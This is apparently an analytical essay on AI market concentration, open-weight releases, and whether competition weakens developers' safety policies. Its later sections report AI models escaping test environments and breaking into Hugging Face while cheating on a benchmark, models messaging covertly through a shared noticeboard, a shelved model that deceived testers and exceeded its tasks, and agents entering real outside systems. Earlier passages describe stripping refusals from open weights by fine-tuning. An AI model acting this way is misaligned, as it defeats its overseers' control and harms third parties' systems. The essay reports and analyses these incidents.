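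Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, release many of the strongest open models. Low prices and downloadable weights help them win customers abroad who might never have signed a contract with a Chinese company. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Some American companies, such as Nvidia, support open models for a different reason. Nvidia loses nothing when another company's model is free, because people still need chips to run it.

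This self-interest was easy to see in July 2026, when the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions". None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign. Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that free models threaten the profits of companies that sell closed ones.

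The letter's signatories argue that open weights keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". That is largely true of using AI but less true of making it, because somebody still has to pay for the training and can keep the next model closed. Open weights also protect against the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, but only if the open models are nearly as capable as those the leading companies keep to themselves.

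### Safeguards that can be removed

The main objection to open weights is that the developer permanently loses control of them. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs, so it can ban a customer who keeps asking about nerve gas. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. People have already done this to thousands of open text models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). If the developer later discovers a danger, it can't patch or withdraw the copies people have downloaded, as it could with a closed model.

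Once one skilled person removes the safeguards, that person can share the altered copy with everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the largest models need money and expertise to run, so for now the risk comes mostly from well-resourced groups. Rented machines and smaller models of equal ability would weaken this protection.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need them too. That same July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, closed commercial models refused to help because the material looked dangerous, so the company used open models instead. The attacking models were themselves closed, so keeping their weights private had not prevented the attack. But closed developers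 could also fix the refusals by giving trusted defenders a version that doesn't refuse.

Another reply is that a release matters only for its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what is already available. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. By this reasoning, the release added little danger. But every developer can make the same argument by comparing its model with the previous release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

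Safeguards that experts can remove may still stop people who would misuse an AI model only if it were easy. In the model used in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), such safeguards are worth having when the casual misuse they prevent outweighs the trouble they cause defenders. The paper also shows that a release can help attackers more than defenders even if attackers would soon have found another AI model. In one example, allowing for those alternatives cuts the release's value to attackers to 14% of what it would otherwise be, and its value to defenders to 61%. But the released model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, so attackers still gain slightly more, 0.68 compared with 0.61.

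Biology may be a field where attackers have that kind of advantage. Writing for Anthropic in July, Amodei argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. He said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and he described models without dangerous abilities as a "public good". He wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. His company would gain if tests held back free competitors, but the requirement would also apply to Anthropic.

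Cyberattacks provide some evidence of how urgent the problem is. In July, American and British government testers found that in all 41 tasks Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is reassuring about Kimi K3, but open models are only months behind closed ones. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws, and at first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

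Z.ai's delay is a simple form of the staged release that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends, in which a developer publishes weights only after the model passes defined safety tests. For an open model, those tests have to include versions with the safeguards removed. A delay gives defenders time to fix the software flaws that the model can find. It helps less against a biological weapon, because defenders can't make people immune to it in a few weeks.

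### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can spread caution as well as recklessness. He calls this the "race to the top", and restated the idea in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When engineers join a company because of a careful practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can copy any safety technique that a company publishes.

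In the Armstrong model of an AI race, every precaution slows a team down. Amodei in effect claims that a careful team regains some of that speed through better staff and more sales. He doesn't say the team regains all of it, and he calls the race to the bottom "very real".

Amodei also admits that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A careful company therefore has to stay near the front for others to copy it, but each of its advances gives competitors a reason to hurry. The strategy reduces risk only if it makes competitors careful enough to offset the faster pace. It also recommends what Anthropic's investors would want anyway, which is a reason to ask for better evidence than Amodei's memories of hiring. He says, however, that the company has several times given up revenue for its mission.

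Economic theory gives some support to the claim about customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a model bear some of the cost when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety, but the result doesn't cover competition between developers. The incentive also has the gap that Askell and colleagues described, since many of the people AI could harm aren't customers.

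If Amodei is right, careful practices should start at one company and soon appear at its competitors, before any law requires them. Competitors would copy expensive practices, such as delaying a profitable model, as well as cheap ones, such as publishing a policy. Developers with a reputation for carelessness would have to pay more to hire the same people and would lose business customers after a serious incident. Copying would also be less common between American and Chinese developers, which seldom recruit from each other.

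Timing alone can't show whether competition led a company to adopt a safety measure, because governments and accidents can prompt every company to make similar changes at once. For example, Anthropic has given outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and the White House has called for similar steps across the industry. If a competitor now does the same, it may be responding to recruits, to Anthropic's example or to the White House. The companies hold the records that could distinguish these explanations, such as why candidates turned down job offers and what customers asked for before they signed.

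## Whether the concentration will last

The urgency of these concerns depends on how long a few developers will stay ahead. If they lead only because the technology is young, regulators would not need to break them up, because their lead would soon end on its own. If the cost of development keeps everyone else out, the leaders will become harder to dislodge every year.

### Why a large training bill favours few suppliers

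In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made the main case for lasting concentration in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, and answering one more question costs it little.

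To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and $40 to serve each customer for as long as it is on sale, and 300 million customers will each pay up to $100.

| Suppliers | Customers each | Training cost per customer | Total cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 million | $20 | $60 |
| 3 | 100 million | $60 | $100 |
| 6 | 50 million | $120 | $160 |

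Three suppliers can just break even, and a fourth would push them all into loss. If the next model costs $12 billion to train and nothing else changes, only one supplier can cover its costs. But if the better model also attracts 600 million customers, the market can support three again. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra say that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market can support while better models enlarge the market, and that it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

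One model can also do many jobs, such as editing text, checking code and planning holidays. A company that sells it for all these uses spreads the cost of training across them, while a specialist has to recover its costs from one market.

The data a popular developer collects from its users also strengthens its position, though Korinek and Vipra don't think it is the main source of improvement in models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can help the company that is behind if each extra batch improves a model less than the one before. In that case, data from another million users could improve a newcomer's model far more than the model of a developer that already has a billion users.

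In 2023 Vipra and Korinek concluded that a single producer would be most efficient, because nobody would pay twice to train much the same model, but would have too much power over its customers. They suggested that governments might have to regulate the leading developers rather like electricity companies, with rules on price, quality and access.

No monopoly had formed by November 2024. Sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought the leaders' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But the count of 16 makes the market look more open than it was, since GPT-4 was 20 months old by then and its successors were much better. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic were the top four developers on the leaderboard that month, and all four are still among the five American developers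 with the most compute.

Low prices may not last either. In the example, three suppliers that undercut one another down to $40 would never recover their training costs, and some would have to leave the market. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of price wars and heavy losses before the few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

### The cheap follower

Suppose another company waits a few months and makes a nearly equal model for $300 million. With only 10 million customers, its total cost is $70 per customer. If customers value its model at $15 less than a leader's, no leader can charge more than $85. Three leaders would then earn $4.5 billion each after serving costs, too little to cover the $6 billion each spends on training. Two leaders could still cover that cost. The follower therefore lowers prices but also reduces the number of companies that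 can afford to train frontier models.

If customers saw no difference and the follower grew to 100 million customers, it could sell at $43. A company could then recover the cost of a frontier model only from what it earned before the follower arrived. The leaders' profits therefore depend on how long followers take and how much customers care about any remaining difference.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best recent example of such a follower. When it went on sale in October 2026, it cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to Opus's 58 on an index of general ability, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's and Google's best models at the time both scored 53. But OpenAI also sold another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same price as Kimi, so a leader can compete on price too.

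Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the delay by finding, for each open-weight model, the first closed model on public sale to reach the same score. He then counts the days from the closed model's release to the publication of the open weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

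Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found about twice the lag that Raschka found on general benchmarks. An open-weight model that can replace a leading model in office work can therefore still be a poor substitute when the task is finding security flaws.

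It is less clear that the lag is shrinking. The research firm SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models and agents. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that in each era open models took half as long to match the first closed model of the new kind as they had in the era before. That is a short trend, with only two halvings. Raschka's figures don't show a steady fall. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

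Both findings can be right, because they measure from different starting points. The leaders may lose the benefit of each breakthrough sooner than they used to, but still stay a few months ahead by making the next one. The followers' current abilities may matter more to customers than how many days behind they are. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

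### How followers save money

One way to catch up cheaply is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that is behind sends the stronger model many questions and programming tasks. It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest.

The follower saves money because it skips much of the trial and error that the leader paid for. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different approaches and receives a reward when one succeeds, so it may fail thousands of times before it finds a method for a hard problem. The follower pays only for the leader's worked solutions, which show its model the method at once.

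In 2023 distillation didn't look like much of a threat. Stanford researchers had trained Alpaca, a small version of Meta's Llama, on ChatGPT's answers. Vipra and Korinek cited later research which found that such imitations did well on everyday questions but lacked the original's breadth and depth. Followers now start with far stronger models of their own, so they can make better use of what they copy. Cloutier and colleagues name distillation as one reason no method stays secret for long. US security agencies have accused several Chinese developers of using distillation on an industrial scale.

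Distillation has limits. A follower can't query an unreleased model. The owner of a released model can hide the model's intermediate reasoning and close accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Distillation also helps a follower match the model it copies more than surpass it, so a company that wants to lead still needs its own research.

Better algorithms also save money. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100, and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140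 million, which plenty of companies could pay.

The final training run is only part of the cost, however. Korinek and Vipra note that cost estimates usually leave out the trial runs that come before it, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need machines to test their ideas, and many of the ideas fail. Much of the fixed cost at the frontier therefore goes to finding out what to train. A follower avoids much of this cost by learning the answer from a published paper, a former employee of the leader or the leader's own model. But if the leader keeps an algorithm secret, the same progress widens its lead.

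### What could keep the leaders ahead

According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, equal to about 3% of the American economy. The hyperscalers were raising their capital spending by around 70% a year, and it took up most of their operating profits. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

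OpenAI and Anthropic are also taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the two used 15% to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its deliberately simple illustration, if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. Companies behind them would have to rent what was left. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks these two companies are the most likely cause.

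Once the two companies have absorbed most of the spare computing capacity, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically. So the two companies' share of compute can keep rising for some years, but they probably can't keep growing at their present rate.

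Developers' spending is public, but they keep some models to themselves. Raschka acknowledges that closed developers may have reached his benchmark scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for two months before selling it, a follower that seems three months behind is five months behind. Private models also appear able to affect the world before anyone outside the company can use or distil them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

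Private models also help to build their successors. Korinek and Vipra call this the "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best model does faster research and so builds an even better model. In 2024 they cited Google, where AI produced more than a quarter of new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. But research involves more than code, and a team that programs ten times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Korinek and Vipra add that the loop lets the top developer extend its lead only if progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly.

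If the loop is strong, a lag of a few months could matter a great deal. Suppose a follower is three months behind, and the leader's newest model makes the leader's research ten times as fast, while the follower's older model makes the follower's research only three times as fast. Over the next three months, the leader would make what used to be 30 months of progress, and the follower would make nine. The gap, measured at the old pace, would grow from three months to 24.

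Measuring the lag in calendar time would hide this. At its new speed, the leader covers those 24 months of progress in about ten weeks, so a measurement like Raschka's would show the lag falling from 13 weeks to ten, and the follower would seem to be catching up. The exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear could also arise this way in a market that looked competitive.

### Four possible markets, and a crash

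Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, sorts the possibilities by asking how interchangeable AI models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Maximilian Gahntz advises the Economic Democracy Fund and is a fellow at Mozilla, which favours open-source AI. His two questions give four scenarios:

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
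| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Companies that build applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application builders |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Little | Companies with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | The largest technology companies and the leading developers |

Kimi's price and scores suggest that the market for everyday work is moving towards Brent Crude AI, a scenario named after a grade of oil, in which suppliers' models are about equally good but expensive to develop. If distillation and better algorithms keep making it cheaper to catch up, that market could turn into Generic AI, where models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. The market for work such as finding security flaws or doing AI research looks more like Big AI, since customers will pay a great deal for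 the best model and the leaders may keep that model private. One company could sell in both markets, offering most customers a commodity and the rest a model that no competitor has.

Gahntz argues that only the Big AI scenario would justify the leading developers' very high valuations. He also concludes that the suppliers of chips and computing capacity win in all four scenarios. The AI Now Institute argued much the same about the big cloud companies. If that is right, Anthropic or OpenAI could lose its lead within a few years while Nvidia, Amazon and Google kept theirs.

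A fall in investment could also concentrate the industry. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares AI with the railways. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warns that a crash could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railway building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and in the early 1870s spending on it reached nearly 5% of the country's output, according to Fortune (2026). According to *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from CITP, a research centre at Princeton University, the industry consolidated after the panic of 1873, J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track.

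AI companies with profits from another business are best placed to survive a crash. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn money from search, software, shopping and advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely far more on outside investors and owe their suppliers large fixed sums. A developer that couldn't pay would have to negotiate with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are also its shareholders and competitors. Its easiest option might be to sell itself to one of them. Competition authorities sometimes allow sales they would normally block when the alternative is bankruptcy, which is a good reason to settle the rules before a crash.

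A crash could also help newcomers. Chips and data centres would become cheaper to rent, and experienced engineers would be looking for work. CITP suggests that open-weight models could still be useful, since people could keep running and improving them after their makers had failed. But the largest tech companies could buy the cheap hardware too, and somebody would still have to pay for the next model. Those companies are also less secure than they were, because AI spending now takes most of their operating profits.

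### What to measure

Reiko Aoki, an economist at Japan's competition authority, recommends that regulators track several indicators rather than rely on one measure of concentration. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) lists market power, entry and growth, innovation, changes in rank, switching between suppliers, and access to essential inputs. She would weight them differently for each technology and adjust the weights as a market develops.

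Switching between AI models should be measured by how much customers spend on each. When an open model matches a closed one on benchmarks at half the price, regulators could record how much paid work moves to the open model over the following months and how far the closed model's price falls. If little work moves and the price barely falls, the models aren't interchangeable in practice.

The barrier to entry is the full cost of reaching a given level of ability, including salaries and failed experiments. Regulators would need to compare that cost with the revenue a newcomer could expect. A newcomer can survive rising costs if the market grows faster, as in the example of the $12 billion model. Regulators could also compare each developer's fixed payments with its income and cash to judge which developers would survive a crash.

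Lags should be measured from the day a developer first has a model working internally, a date developers could report to a regulator in confidence. Dates alone would still miss cases where the lag shrinks while the gap in ability grows. An evaluator could detect these by giving matched teams the same research problems and the same number of chips, with one team using a leader's best private model and the other using the best open one. If the team with the private model finished only slightly sooner, followers would have a good chance of keeping up. If it finished several times faster, and that ratio rose with each new model, followers could fall further behind in ability even with a lag of only three months.

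## Whether competition makes developers less careful

According to the theory of AI races, a leader whose rivals are a few months behind will skip precautions to stay ahead. That prediction can now be compared with what developers have done since they began publishing safety policies in 2023. They have rewritten some of those policies, held back models and lost control of several AI agents.

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

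Most leading developers have a written policy that ties their precautions to what a model can do. If tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer promises stronger filters and tighter security around the model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

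The clause requires OpenAI to confirm first that the risks have really changed. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) justifies the clause on the grounds that a competitor's unprotected model makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards achieve less.

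Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. Anyone OpenAI turns away can go to the competitor. OpenAI could then relax its filters to stop only 60% and argue that hardly anyone gains help they couldn't already get. This is the same "marginal risk" argument used for releasing open-weight models, and here it lets the most careless developer set the baseline for everyone else. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute. The promised public announcement would still be useful because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI had used the clause.

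Anthropic made a bigger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if a careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet.

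Competition is only part of the explanation that Anthropic (2026) gave when it announced the change, and a developer with no rivals would have had most of the other problems it described. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that politicians in Washington had become more interested in growth than in safety, and that some of the protections it had in mind may be impossible for any company to achieve alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from government agencies.

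An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will still make promises about delay. Three of the rows below come from the appendix, and the last is the case it leaves out:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
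| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that an AI model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. People who model AI races worry most about the missing case. Anthropic's promises otherwise closely follow the Armstrong model, in which the leader is also only as careful as its lead allows. The appendix is still in the July 2026 version of the policy.

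Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for it for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that another Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

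In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre also complained that Anthropic was presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible.

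It is unfair to say that Anthropic made the February change quietly, because the company published a long post about it that listed what had gone wrong. Anthropic has a harder time answering the charge that it is racing. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). His experience at both makes him a better witness than most of the signatories, but he is only one person.

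### Models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception in tests, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking for instructions.

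OpenAI was releasing models quickly at the time. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra therefore cost OpenAI less, since it still had a new flagship model to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives people and oversteps its instructions is also a bad product, so a company worried only about sales might have cancelled it too. The decision shows that competition doesn't always lead a company to release a flawed model, but it is weaker evidence of how companies handle dangers that customers would never notice.

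On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

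The appendix didn't obviously require this six-week delay, because Anthropic didn't have a clear lead. So the observers who expected nothing that would interfere with business plans were too pessimistic, at least about a delay of this length. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay holds up perhaps as much progress as a three-month delay would have then.

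Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which suggests that investors don't punish every delay. But Nolan also mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have excited investors instead. The announcement also came 12 days after the MisAnthropic Statement, when the company had particular reason to look careful.

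### How practices spread

Developers copy one another's safety measures, which suggests that competition doesn't always lower standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and that some companies later added filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice, now require large developers to publish policies of this kind.

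Anthropic presents the spread of published safety policies as a success for its "race to the top", but governments were also pressing for them. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to write such policies. OpenAI now publishes a separate document explaining how its practices match the Californian and European rules. A developer that wants to sell in Europe has to meet the European rules even if no recruit or customer asks about them.

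Looser practices have spread too. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause two months later, and Anthropic added its appendix in 2026. Several developers have also dropped their bans on military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that gradually reversed their policies between 2024 and 2026. Competition for defence contracts may partly explain these reversals, but governments also wanted the technology, and some executives think democracies should have it.

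### Ratings of safety and openness

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collects public documents and companies' survey answers, and outside experts use them to grade each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for existential dangers, governance, and sharing information. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company earned an A in any area, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

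The institute's two editions from 2025 give some idea of the trend for the top company and the three that failed in 2026:

| Developer | Summer 2025 | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| SpaceXAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.33 |

The leader's score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has barely moved, while models have become far more capable. In the December 2025 edition, the institute already complained of a "widening gap between capability and safety". If stronger models need stronger precautions, a flat score is a kind of decline, but not the collapse that a race to the bottom would suggest. Meta even rose from sixth place to fourth.

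The three companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and France, and all three have had less capable models than the leaders. That fits the Armstrong model, in which weak teams take the biggest gambles. The grades could also reflect company size, since a smaller company has fewer people to write policies and answer surveys. Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own controls. The objection has some force, because an index that rewards developers for controlling their models will give lower scores to those that release the weights. But a developer can release a model's weights and still publish a serious risk assessment of it.

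Tegmark, who chairs the institute, also signed the MisAnthropic Statement. His signing it is consistent with the institute's grades, because a C+ can be the highest grade given and still be a poor one.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose. Researchers check each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it reveals the sources of its training data or the compute it used, and give one point for each yes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues) reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. Between the last two editions, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Part of the fall is because the researchers made the test tougher, rewriting many indicators for the 2025 edition, and the set of companies also changed.

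Competition affects openness more directly than it affects most other precautions, because rivals can immediately use a training method that a company publishes. But IBM scored 95 in the same edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses, which often need documentation before they can buy. None of them makes models that compete with the best from OpenAI or Google, so they may also have fewer secrets worth keeping.

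### The break-ins of 2026

Models from three of OpenAI's competitors also broke into other people's computers in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported others at Google. Four competitors had the same kind of accident within a few months, which makes haste an obvious possible cause.

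The best evidence that developers are hurrying concerns how they supervise their models. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI spent months training models that could exchange messages through what was in effect a shared noticeboard. The company noticed only after the attack, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. A company that released models less often might have read its logs sooner. But Mowshowitz treats the affair as a failure of operational supervision and safety culture, and such failures can happen without competition, as they did at Chernobyl.

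Shared methods explain the timing of the accidents better than competition does. The developers all train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and test their hacking skills by having them attack a target. An agent that learns to get round obstacles will sometimes get round ones that were meant to stop it. Until recently such agents lacked the skill to do much damage. Then several companies' models acquired it at about the same time. If shared methods are the main cause, a lone developer using them would have had the same accidents, perhaps a year or two later.

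Error also played a part. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. One person can make a mistake like that without any competitive pressure. Competition would have been a cause if somebody had asked for time to check the connection and a manager had refused because of a launch date.

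An investigator could find out whether competition made developers less careful. After an air crash, investigators read maintenance records and interview the crew, and they often learn whether someone put off a repair to save money. Nobody has published a similar inquiry into the AI break-ins. Outsiders have only the companies' own accounts, and companies that kept quiet may have had incidents too.

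### Evidence from other industries

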